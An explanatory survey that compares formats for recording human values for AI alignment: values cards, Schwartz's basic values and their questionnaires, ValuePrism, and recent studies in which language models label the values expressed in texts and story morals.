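# Values cards compared with Schwartz's basic values, ValuePrism and other records of human values

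## Three ways of writing down what people value

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a request; the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. Value alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make such systems act in keeping with what people care about. The first step is to write down what people care about in a format that developers can use to train a model, such as a table of scores, a list of sentences, or a set of short cards. The choice of format matters because two researchers can record the same conviction in different formats and end up with records that have little in common.

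Psychologists began recording what people value long before computer scientists did. Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has spent decades on a theory of basic values and on questionnaires to measure them. AI researchers have more recently made their own records, some written by a language model and some based on interviews. These researchers don't all mean the same thing by "value".

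### A value and its neighbours

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes its definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". An instrumental criterion counts only as a means to something else. In the paper's example, you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend, and you want one that is open and intimate enough for a real talk. Opening hours matter only because you can't eat in a closed restaurant, whereas intimacy is part of what you cherish in the friendship, so on the paper's account only intimacy expresses a value.

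The same evening can illustrate the concepts that people tend to confuse with values.

A preference ranks options without recording the reasons for the ranking. Someone who prefers a Thai restaurant to an Italian one may like the quiet there, have eaten pasta yesterday or have seen an advertisement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main objection to preferences. A record of choices looks the same whether someone puts career ahead of relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, counts security and independence as values, but not a preference for blue ties. For him, a value must hold across situations and serve as a standard for judging behaviour, people and events.

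A goal is an outcome you are trying to bring about, such as getting a table for two by seven o'clock. You can complete a goal, but it would be odd to say that you had completed intimacy. For Klingefjord and his co-authors, goals are often just strategies for pursuing a value. Schwartz, however, defines values as "desirable transsituational goals". Much of this disagreement is verbal, because his goals are things like security and pleasure, which people don't complete either. The disagreement about wealth is real. Schwartz lists wealth as a value, under the heading of power, whereas Edelman and colleagues give acquiring it as an example of what a record of values should leave out, because money is a means. So a person who wants to be rich has a value on Schwartz's questionnaire, but may turn out to have a different one, or none, when an interviewer uses Taylor's definition.

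Norms are rules or expectations that a group shares. Among friends, for example, whoever proposes a dinner might be expected to pay, and phones might stay off the table. You can follow a norm without caring about it, because other people expect you to. Norms also tend to cover particular acts, as Schwartz (2023) points out in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, whereas a value such as honesty may matter at work, in sport, in politics and with strangers. Applause after a concert is a norm, and it is also how the audience expresses appreciation. Edelman and colleagues don't regard norms as inferior to values, and they want AI systems to keep separate records of the two.

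People also express their values as slogans. "Support local business" might steer you towards one restaurant, and it might express something you care about or just show which group you belong to. Edelman and colleagues cite "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" as slogans people offer when asked for their values. Either phrase can signal group membership or summarize a worked-out position on community safety or child welfare, and you can't tell which from the words alone. Survey researchers ran into the same problem. One popular survey asks people to choose the most important aims for their country. Schwartz observes that a person who picks "protecting freedom of speech" may be tolerant and intellectually open, or may be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

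Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental criteria is a bit vague, and the restaurant example shows why. You might want somewhere cheap because you are short of money, or because your friend has lost a job and you don't want to embarrass them. Whether the criterion expresses a value depends on your reason, which nobody can learn without asking you.

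A deeper disagreement is over whether values transcend situations. Schwartz insists that they do, partly for a practical reason. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a four-item survey that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists by the aims they would set for their country. When other researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. An item that refers to a particular situation at least partly measures that situation, so researchers who want to know people's underlying values should avoid such items.

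Klingefjord and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. People who become parents or doctors develop values specific to those roles, such as a good bedside manner, and a person in a city may need different values from a person in a small town. Averaging over such contexts loses the knowledge of which values help where. Each view seems right for its own purpose. Schwartz wants to compare populations, so he needs questions that mean the same thing in a boom and a recession. A chatbot answers one request at a time, which favours records that refer to situations. But it will also meet requests that no record foresaw, and for those a value that applies in many situations is more useful than one that fits a single case perfectly.

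### From a record to training

A record of values doesn't change a model's behaviour until someone connects it to training. A record that allows this is called an alignment target. Klingefjord and colleagues define it as a data structure (an organised collection of information) that developers can turn into an objective function, which training can then approximately optimise. An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to the model's behaviour, which training can then increase. One person's answers to a values questionnaire are not yet an alignment target, because somebody would still have to decide what number a chatbot's reply earns in light of those answers.

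Developers usually build a chatbot by training a model on an enormous amount of text, then tuning it to behave the way they want. Two tuning methods are relevant here.

In tuning on human comparisons, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, usually paid, compare several answers to the same request and mark which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a score, then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. In a shorter variant, they skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons.

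In constitutional AI, or tuning on written principles, a language model replaces most of the people who compare a chatbot's answers. Developers write a fairly short list of principles, and the model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. The developers then tune the chatbot on these judgments much as they would on human ones.

Both methods depend on deciding which answer is better, so a record of values can contribute to training if it helps a human or machine judge decide.

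Each method also has a weakness that explains why researchers looked for other formats. Comparisons contain no reasons, so an outsider can read every one and still not know which values the labelers had in mind. It is also nearly impossible to trace the effect of a single comparison on a single answer. Written principles are in words, but the words leave a lot open. Edelman and colleagues imagine a system instructed to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction is consistent with supplying the answers, which helps the student pass, with refusing, which helps the student learn, and with explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

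In Collective Constitutional AI, a public consultation on rules for a chatbot, participants submitted statements and voted on each other's. Statements with wide support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues ask whether these are values at all. To them, some look like policies and others like goals, and they doubt that two people who vote for the same sentence mean the same thing by it.

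These critics are promoting their own format, the values card, and three of them co-wrote both works. Their objections are easy to check against the examples, and the exam case is especially hard to dismiss. But the objections don't show that values cards do better, and Edelman and colleagues concede that the structured models of value they favour are still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

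### Three kinds of record

A value taxonomy is a fixed list of categories. Researchers settle the list in advance and then give people, texts or models a score on each category. A value corpus is a large dataset that pairs situations or texts with the values that bear on them, and a language model can write most of it. A values card is a short record of what one person attends to when choosing in a certain kind of situation, and it comes out of an interview that a chatbot conducts. One line of each looks like this:

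- Taxonomy, from Schwartz's survey: "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)", which the respondent rates from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).
- Corpus, in the style of ValuePrism, a dataset whose value entries the language model GPT-4 wrote: "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings"; Honesty; opposes.
- Card, with the title "Igniting Curiosity": "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest".

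The corpus line is an example that *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives of its dataset, ValuePrism. The card comes from the study by Klingefjord and colleagues and concerns a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. A survey rating describes a person and mentions no situation, while a ValuePrism entry is about a situation and no particular person. A values card comes from an actual person and describes a kind of situation in which that person would use it.

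A search for "values card" will also turn up two older things with similar names. One is a deck of cards for counselling. Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues (2001), in *Personal Values Card Sort*, printed 83 values on cards, each with a short explanation, and Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues (2011) enlarged the deck to 100. One card in the later version reads "COMPROMISE: to be willing to give and take in reaching agreements". The client sorts the cards into piles by importance, picks out the top five to ten and ranks them. Psychwire, a training company, says on its page *Personal Values Card Sort* that the exercise is common in motivational interviewing, a way of talking with clients about change. In the terms used here the deck is a taxonomy, since Miller and colleagues chose the words beforehand. They seem to have known how little the words convey, because they say the benefit of the exercise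 often comes from the interview afterwards, when the counsellor asks what a chosen value means to the client and how the client has shown it in daily life.

*Value Cards* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a classroom kit for teaching computer science students about the social effects of machine learning. Students debate which of eight models a court should use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Model Cards list each model's accuracy and error rates, Persona Cards describe what a judge, a defendant, a community member or a fairness advocate would worry about, and Checklist Cards prompt the discussion. The defendant's card, for instance, gives a low rate of false alarms as the top priority. Shen, Wu and colleagues wrote the personas themselves, so the cards don't record what any actual defendant said.

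### Three questions for any format

The choice of format affects what a record of people's values captures, what it loses, and what models can be trained to do with it.

In the restaurant example, your concern for your friend would appear on Schwartz's questionnaire, if at all, as high ratings for words such as "loyal" and "helpful". A researcher could use those ratings to compare you with respondents in dozens of countries. A corpus like ValuePrism might contain the action "choosing a quiet restaurant to reconnect with a friend" and list friendship as a value that supports it. This ties a value to an action, which the questionnaire doesn't do. A values card might include the line "places where neither of you has to raise your voice", which a stranger could use to choose a restaurant for you.

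What a record leaves out is harder to notice than what it includes, because a finished record looks complete. The questionnaire leaves out the evening and everything you looked for in it. The corpus entry leaves you out, so it doesn't show how much friendship matters to you compared with, say, saving money. The card includes both you and the evening, but it is hard to count how many people share your value, because somebody first has to decide when two cards with different wording describe the same one.

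Training is the strictest test of a record of values. Klingefjord and colleagues require that the values in an alignment target be understandable to people, clear enough for someone to judge a model's behaviour by them, and possible to reconcile across different people. A rating of 6 for social justice is easy to understand but gives someone judging a model's behaviour very little to go on. A model can learn to predict the ValuePrism label "Honesty, opposes", but that is a different skill from being honest. The lines on a values card describe things to look for in an answer, but the cards include no rule for which should take priority when two conflict, and Klingefjord and colleagues left the training itself for later work.

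## Schwartz's basic values and the questionnaires that measure them

Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon proposed six types of value in 1931, and Milton Rokeach published a list of 36 values in 1973, but they gave little reason for stopping at those numbers. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz set out to learn what people value, whether a list could be complete, whether a value means the same thing to different groups, and how values relate to each other. His account of how values relate distinguishes his work from the earlier lists, because it let him predict which values go together and which conflict.

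### What counts as a value

Schwartz's full definition of values has four parts.

Schwartz's basic values are goals, so they differ in what the people who hold them want. Someone who values security wants safety, and someone who values stimulation wants novelty.

Schwartz's basic values apply across situations, so someone who wants safety only on aeroplanes doesn't hold security as a value in his sense. Schwartz accepts that people may put different values first at work and at home, but he treats this as variation around their general priorities.

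People consider some values more important than others. Hardly anyone is against fairness or fun, so you learn little about people from a list of the things they approve of. People differ in how they rank their values, and the ranking matters because most decisions promote one value at the expense of another. For example, quitting a steady job to travel gives you more stimulation but less security.

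Values serve as guiding principles, although people often apply them without noticing. Schwartz adds that values are tied to feelings and that a person's ranking of them is fairly stable over time.

### The ten values and the circle

In Schwartz's theory, values come from three problems that people face everywhere: meeting their bodily needs, coordinating with others, and ensuring that their groups survive. From these he derived ten basic values, which he expects people in every culture to recognise. The right-hand column below shows how he later divided them.

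| Basic value | What people who hold it pursue | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | One value |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | One value |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | One value |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
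| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | Keeping up the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

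The ten values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible because a person can pursue both in a single action, such as taking up surfing, which is both exciting and enjoyable. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Schwartz gives the example of defying authority, which fits self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity.

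Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Conservation here means preserving order and the past, while protecting nature comes under universalism. The other axis runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), or roughly from your own interests to other people's. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

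Because the values form a circle, Schwartz can predict how all ten relate to a trait or behaviour. For example, religious people tend to rate tradition high and hedonism low. If the circle is right, the link with religiosity should weaken steadily from tradition to hedonism in either direction around it. If a value breaks the pattern, Schwartz suspects that several kinds of motivation drive the behaviour.

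Schwartz also compares his circle of values to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange and where you draw the line is up to you. In 1992 he wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". Hundreds of later studies nonetheless treated the ten values as separate.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, returned to that remark and divided the same circle into nineteen values. They looked for separate ideas inside each of the ten definitions, then checked whether respondents in earlier studies had answered the corresponding questions differently. The evidence for splitting self-direction was strong. Excitement, novelty and challenge did not separate in the data, so the researchers kept stimulation as one value. They kept dependability as a separate kind of benevolence, though the evidence for this was rather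 thin. Two of the nineteen fill gaps between older values. Face, which means protecting your public image, lies between power and security, and humility lies between conformity and benevolence.

The finer list can show differences that the shorter one misses. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while personal security didn't predict that opinion. A single score for security would have mixed the two, and a reader might have concluded that opponents of immigration fear for their own safety.

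### The two questionnaires

The older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 57 items, each a word or phrase with a short explanation, such as "daring" ("seeking adventure"). Respondents first read through a list and pick the values that matter most and least to them, then rate the rest relative to those on a scale from −1 to 7. The scale is mostly positive because respondents give mostly positive ratings.

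This method assumes that people can report values they have already put into words. It worked less well with teenagers and people with less schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity.

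The word "values" doesn't appear. Respondents deliberately compare the stranger with themselves, rather than the reverse, so that they think about what she wants, the one thing they know about her. If they compared themselves with the stranger, they might start thinking about other parts of their self-image.

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compares the versions of the questionnaires. Nine in ten people finish the older survey in 10 to 20 minutes. The portrait questionnaire has 21, 40 or 57 items. The shortest version takes two to five minutes, which suits the European Social Survey, a recurring survey of attitudes across Europe. Researchers still use the 57-item version, which has three portraits for each of the nineteen values. For *On being better than average in values*, 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia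 rated the portraits twice, once for themselves and once for most other people.

### Why researchers subtract each person's mean

Some people rate every item on a questionnaire highly, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale, so a 5 from one person may mean less than a 4 from another. Schwartz also thinks that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers want to know how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values. They measure this by subtracting the person's average rating from each of their scores, which they call centring.

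For example, an invented respondent, Maria, fills in a shortened portrait questionnaire with two items for each of the ten values. Her ratings are also invented.

| Value | Maria's two ratings | Average | After subtracting 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5, 6 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Stimulation | 4, 4 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Hedonism | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Achievement | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Power | 3, 2 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
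| Security | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Conformity | 4, 4 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Tradition | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Benevolence | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |

Maria's twenty ratings add up to 90, so her mean is 4.5. Her 5.0 for security is only half a point above that mean, and three other values matter more to her. Suppose Tom, also invented, scores 5.0 on security too, but has a mean of 3.5 across all his answers. His centred score is +1.5, so security is a much higher priority for him than for Maria.

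The centred scores also place Maria on the two axes. Benevolence and universalism average +1.25, while power and achievement average −1.0, so she leans heavily towards self-transcendence. Self-direction and stimulation average +0.25, while security, conformity and tradition average −0.33, so she leans only slightly towards openness.

Centring removes differences in how highly people rate the values overall. Everyone's ten centred scores add up to zero, including Maria's. If her sister rated every item one point lower, the two would have the same profile, even if Maria really does care more about everything.

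### Evidence from other cultures

In his 1992 study of 20 countries, Schwartz found that most single values had reasonably similar meanings across most of the groups. By 1994 he was drawing on 97 samples from 44 countries. The portrait questionnaire then let researchers test people whom the older survey suited poorly. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues gave it to representative samples in South Africa (3,210 people) and Italy (5,867) and to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The relations among the values resembled the theoretical circle.

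The first test of the nineteen values, in 2012, used 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them university students. The largest test, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), pooled 53,472 people's answers to 32 language versions of the 57-item questionnaire. Researchers in each place had recruited their own participants, mostly whoever was convenient, and many of the samples are young.

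Schwartz and Cieciuch first measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is usually between 0 and 1 and rises as people give more consistent answers to items meant to measure the same thing. For the narrow values, which have only three items each, they counted an alpha above 0.60 as satisfactory. The average was 0.70, and fifteen of the nineteen values met this standard in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Personal security met it in only 16 groups and humility in 4. For the ten broader values the average was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the 40-item questionnaire, 0.61 for the Schwartz Value Survey and 0.57 for the short version in the European Social Survey.

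They then tested the circle by using the correlations between answers to draw a map on which values that people rate similarly lie close together. On the map for all 49 groups combined, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the order the theory predicts. The researchers then compared each group's map with the combined one. All 49 matched it well on one dimension and 40 on the other, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match. Each group's answers were included in the combined map, but because the 49 groups were weighted equally, this probably didn't improve any group's match much. I think the result is strong evidence for the order of the values, and weaker evidence that there are exactly nineteen of them.

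The study also found that the items related to their values in much the same way in every group, with some doubt about power and achievement. Researchers can therefore compare which values different populations put first, or check whether people who value tradition more tend to be more religious in both Poland and Peru. But the study didn't establish that people who care equally about a value give the same answer in every country, so Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing average scores. For example, the results could show that two countries both put benevolence above power, but not that one cares more about benevolence because it scores 0.2 higher.

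The order of values is very similar across societies. Caring for people close to you ranked highest and power over others lowest. In earlier studies, a person's country explained on average only 2 to 12 percent of the differences between individuals. If nearly every society puts benevolence near the top, you learn little about Singapore from finding that it does too. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, therefore recommend comparing each group with the common ranking to see where the group differs.

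Evidence that links the ratings to what people think and do is harder to summarise. Schwartz's theory predicts that a behaviour's strongest correlations will be with values on one side of the circle and its weakest with those on the other, but not how large any of them should be. Even if the theory is right, the correlation between one value and one act could be small, because a single act usually serves several values and also depends on money and opportunity. Splitting a value into parts helps show where a correlation comes from. When researchers separated self-direction into thought and action, only the thought part accounted for its well-known correlation with the personality trait openness.

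### Neighbours that won't come apart

Statisticians have long complained that the ten values overlap. People who rate conformity high also tend to rate tradition high, and an item meant to measure one value often measures a neighbouring one. That makes it hard to know which of the two explains a difference in behaviour. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, describe a trade-off between using similar items and covering the whole theory. In their analysis of the portrait questionnaire, the item about being rich worked as a measure of achievement, although Schwartz had written it for power.

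How well the ten values separate depends on the test. On the maps, all ten occupied separate regions in 79 percent of the European Social Survey's samples but only 30 percent of the Schwartz Value Survey's. Some of the gap arises because the European samples were large and came from fairly rich countries, which makes separation easier. In a stricter method, researchers say in advance which items belong to which value, then check whether the answers fit. Schwartz and Cieciuch acknowledge that, by this method, the European Social Survey's 21 items distinguish only seven values.

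Schwartz and colleagues reply that the overlap follows from the theory. If values shade into each other like colours, a questionnaire that covers the whole circle will have items near the borders. Schwartz had also chosen varied items to capture everything in each definition, and varied items produce less consistent answers. The refined theory was meant to help, because narrower values allow more similar items.

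It helped, though not everywhere. Of the 49 groups, the values under self-transcendence separated in almost all, and those under openness and conservation in the great majority. Power over people, power over resources and achievement separated cleanly in only 22. Schwartz and Cieciuch got the other groups to fit by adjusting the statistical model, for instance by allowing that "have ambitions" and "be successful" are close in meaning. A fit achieved by adjusting the model after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a prediction that worked the first time. They also found that these three values separated less well in poorer countries, and they speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less to people who are struggling to get by.

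The colour-wheel reply seems to me a fair defence of the theory, because the theory makes a claim about the order of the values, and that order has held up quite well. It doesn't much help a researcher who needs to know whether someone acted out of conformity or tradition. Also, if the boundaries are arbitrary, failing to find them can never count against the theory, and finding them can't count strongly in its favour. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that researchers may have to accept unreliable measurement of humility.

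### What people picture when they rate a value

Two people can also give a value the same rating but have quite different behaviour in mind. Turkish respondents, for example, value equality about as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most European countries, people who valued equality more in the abstract also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

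Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, studied the concrete examples that people connect with a value, which they call "instantiations". They took 23 values from Schwartz's survey and asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value mattered, who was there and what they did.

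Some answers did reflect national circumstances. Indian participants brought up caste when they wrote about equality, and some Brazilians mentioned electric fences when they wrote about family security. For protecting the environment, 62 percent of the Brazilians wrote about putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. More than half of the British participants connected creativity with art, but hardly any Indians did.

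Hanel and colleagues had expected many such differences between countries but found only a few, because people within each country disagreed so much with each other. For most values, no example came to mind for even half of the participants in any country, and in India this was true of every value. So the worry applies at least as much to two students in Cardiff as to one in Cardiff and one in João Pessoa. The Indian result is less certain than the others because many of the answers were short and hard to interpret.

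In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom read examples of behaviour and chose which of six values each example promoted, or "don't know". The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 examples to the value the researchers intended, and the British matched 110 of 137. Many of the examples each group read came from the other country. British students had seldom thought of saving water as a way to protect the environment, but they recognised it as one when they read it. Both groups matched every example of honesty, one of the clearest values.

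This supports Schwartz's theory, since people seem to share the abstract meaning of a value even though different examples come to mind. Still, the matching task was fairly easy, because the researchers drew the five wrong options at random from their list of values. A few of the mismatches were also large. Most Brazilians (84 percent) connected "Living your own life and not following the crowd" with self-discipline, while most of the British (83 percent) connected it with freedom. Schwartz's circle places self-discipline under conformity and freedom under self-direction, so the two groups put the same behaviour on opposite sides.

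The examples people think of affect how they act on a value as well as how they understand it. In earlier experiments, people who had thought about a typical example of a value were more likely to act on that value afterwards than people who had thought about an unusual one. One person who rates protecting the environment highly might recycle and another might give up flying, and a researcher who has only their ratings can't tell who does which.

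### Why the questions stay abstract

Schwartz deliberately leaves situations out of his questionnaires, partly because rising prices or unemployment can sway the answers. In his proposal to the European Social Survey, published in its *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he also complains that researchers usually measure values with attitude questions about one area of life at a time, such as religion, work or politics. This makes their findings piecemeal, because a question about church attendance has no counterpart at work. He wanted a small set of broad motives that could help explain attitudes in any of these areas.

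Abstract questions also make it easier to compare people who live very different lives. A question about whether to report a colleague who steals makes little sense to a pensioner or a subsistence farmer, but both can respond to "It is important to her to have a good time" by supplying situations from their own lives. If the questions had named one situation, the answers would have depended on whether respondents had ever been in it, even though Hanel and colleagues found that the situations people supply differ a great deal. Abstraction also lets researchers apply Schwartz's list of values to material that nobody wrote with it in mind, including the output of chatbots.

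Schwartz recommends that researchers interested in a specific context change the instructions and ask respondents to rate each portrait as it applies to them in that context, such as at work or with their family. This gives a separate set of scores for each setting, on the same ten or nineteen values. The scores could show that Maria cares more about conformity in the office than at home, but not what she looks for when a colleague asks her to keep a secret, which is the kind of detail a values card interview is meant to bring out.

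## Schwartz's values as labels for text and targets for models

Questionnaires measure the values of the people who fill them in, so researchers need another way to identify the values expressed in a speech or news article. They use Schwartz's definitions to label each passage with whichever of the ten or nineteen values it involves. With enough labelled passages, they can train a model to do the labelling. They can also adjust a model until its answers fit a given set of value scores.

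### Labelling arguments and sentences

The ValueEval competitions gave computer scientists shared data for this task. In 2023 the entrants' programs had to identify the values behind arguments, each consisting of a premise, a conclusion and a stance for or against it. In an invented example, someone who opposes a ban on fast food because adults should decide what they eat is appealing to self-direction. In 2024 the organisers switched to single sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and to the nineteen narrower values. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses the English version of the 2024 data, about 74,000 sentences. The best English entry in that competition, which Yeste co-wrote, scored only about 0.28 out of 1.

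The score is a macro-F1. For each value, F1 combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of the correct labels that the program found, and it is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for all nineteen values, so humility, which rarely comes up in political texts, counts as much as societal security, which comes up often.

Part of the problem was the cut-off for applying a label. A labelling program gives each value a probability and normally applies the label when the probability passes 0.5. Rare values seldom reach that level, even in sentences that express them. Yeste and Rosso's standard model scored 0.282 with the usual cut-off and 0.315 with a better one, chosen using sentences they had set aside. A combination of several models reached 0.332, and open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers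 inside a model) scored lower than that.

Deciding whether a sentence expresses any value was easier, with an F1 of about 0.73. But roughly half the sentences express one, so a program that always answered yes would get about 0.67. A single sentence may contain too little information, since a value is sometimes clear only from the surrounding text. Yeste and Rosso also used only one corpus, which was machine-translated, and they limited themselves to one consumer graphics card, so a larger model might well do better.

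### Which values models confuse

When nineteen values appear with uneven frequency, it is hard to tell which mistakes come from the values themselves. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) uses Schwartz's ten values, with 100 short Russian texts for each.

The researchers started with 70,649 texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics or messages that earlier researchers had marked as inappropriate. A model trained to label values labelled the texts, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again. The two models chose the same value for only a third of these. From that third, the researchers kept the texts with the highest scores for each value. Two people then read each of the 1,000 remaining texts and picked the most prominent value from the list of ten. For 95 percent of the texts, at least one of the two readers picked the models' label, but the readers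 agreed on only 62.4 percent.

The researchers then asked 21 models to rank the three most fitting values for each text, and analysed the 20 that reliably gave usable answers. The first choice matched the reference label 68.3 percent of the time, and one of the three choices matched it 89.2 percent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched it with 85.9 percent of its first choices, compared with 78.1 percent for the human annotators. Gemma's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it understands values better than they do, because two models had set the reference labels, and a high score may partly show that a model resembles those two.

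About half of the wrong first choices were neighbours of the right value on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4 percent if each model had spread its usual mistakes at random. You would expect this if values shade into each other. But blurred boundaries should produce errors in both directions, and many of these errors went only one way:

| Correct value | Value the models chose | How often | Reverse error |
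|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Only stimulation and hedonism seem hard to tell apart in the way two similar colours are. When models mistook universalism for benevolence, they typically read concern for everyone as kindness between individuals, so they could treat a demand for equal access as a story about charity. How often they did this varied a lot between models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence.

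Errors in one direction don't cancel out when you add up the labels. The models' totals overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. A researcher who used these models to profile a newspaper or a political party would probably find it less attached to order and custom than it is. Each model errs differently, so no single correction would fix this.

The human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples, whereas the models saw only the names of the ten values. Giving the models definitions might remove some of the one-way errors. Chetvergov and colleagues also warn that they kept the clearest texts and that everyone had to choose exactly one value. In the first round of labelling, GPT-4.1-mini could answer "none", and it did so for 12 to 31 percent of the texts, depending on the value the other model had assigned.

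### Lessons that match none of the ten values

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used software to translate plot summaries of fourteen novels, from fourteen countries, into fourteen languages. Three people read each of the 196 versions and wrote down the moral of the story, which gave 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote one moral per version, 392 in all, under instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country in question. GPT-4o and Gemini then separately labelled which of Schwartz's ten values each moral involved, and "none" was a common answer.

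GPT-4o labeled 35.9 percent of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 2.6 percent of the morals that models wrote. Gemini's figures were 4.8 and 0.1 percent. The last figure can't be a simple count, because 0.1 percent of 392 is less than one moral. The next table gives the percentage of morals that each annotator connected with some of the values.

| Value | People's morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
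|---|---|---|---|
| Security, labelled by GPT-4o | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 |
| Security, labelled by Gemini | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction, labelled by GPT-4o | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 |
| Self-direction, labelled by Gemini | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Power, labelled by GPT-4o | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Power, labelled by Gemini | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The morals people drew from one story, a Dutch detective novel, suggest why the list fits people's lessons badly. They include "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy." These are observations about life, whereas Schwartz's values are goals, and it is hard to say what goal someone has in mind when they remark that detectives make mistakes. The poor fit is probably because much of what people learn from a story isn't a value in Schwartz's sense, rather than because he overlooked an eleventh value.

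The models wrote morals that sound more like Schwartz's list of values. For the same novel, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals, and the labelling instructions give justice as an example of universalism. Some of the match may therefore come from shared vocabulary.

The two annotators, Gemini and GPT-4o, had different thresholds for labeling a moral as expressing a value. Gemini found security in 65 percent of the human morals and GPT-4o in 17 percent. The share of human morals that fit Schwartz's list is 64 percent by one annotator's labels and 95 percent by the other's, and the study gives no basis for choosing between them. They agreed on 85.3 percent of their yes-or-no decisions, but most of those decisions were "no", which makes high agreement easy to reach. They also ranked the values in a similar order, so comparisons between human and model morals are safer than any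 single percentage. Wu and Piper ask readers to use the labels only for such comparisons.

There are further reasons for caution. GPT-4o and Gemini labelled morals that they had written themselves, and no person checked the labels on a large scale. The main text also names GPT-4o as the annotator where the appendix names o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. Wu and Piper replaced about 12 percent of the human morals because they looked like AI output. This was a sensible precaution against participants who used chatbots, but it also removed the human morals most similar to the models'. They repeated their tests of how similar the morals' meanings were with the discarded morals put back, and the results held, but they describe no such rerun for the value labels. In the worst case, where every replacement matched no value and every discarded moral had matched one, the human share without a value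 would still be above 20 percent by GPT-4o's labels. By Gemini's labels, where the original gap was under five points, the difference could disappear.

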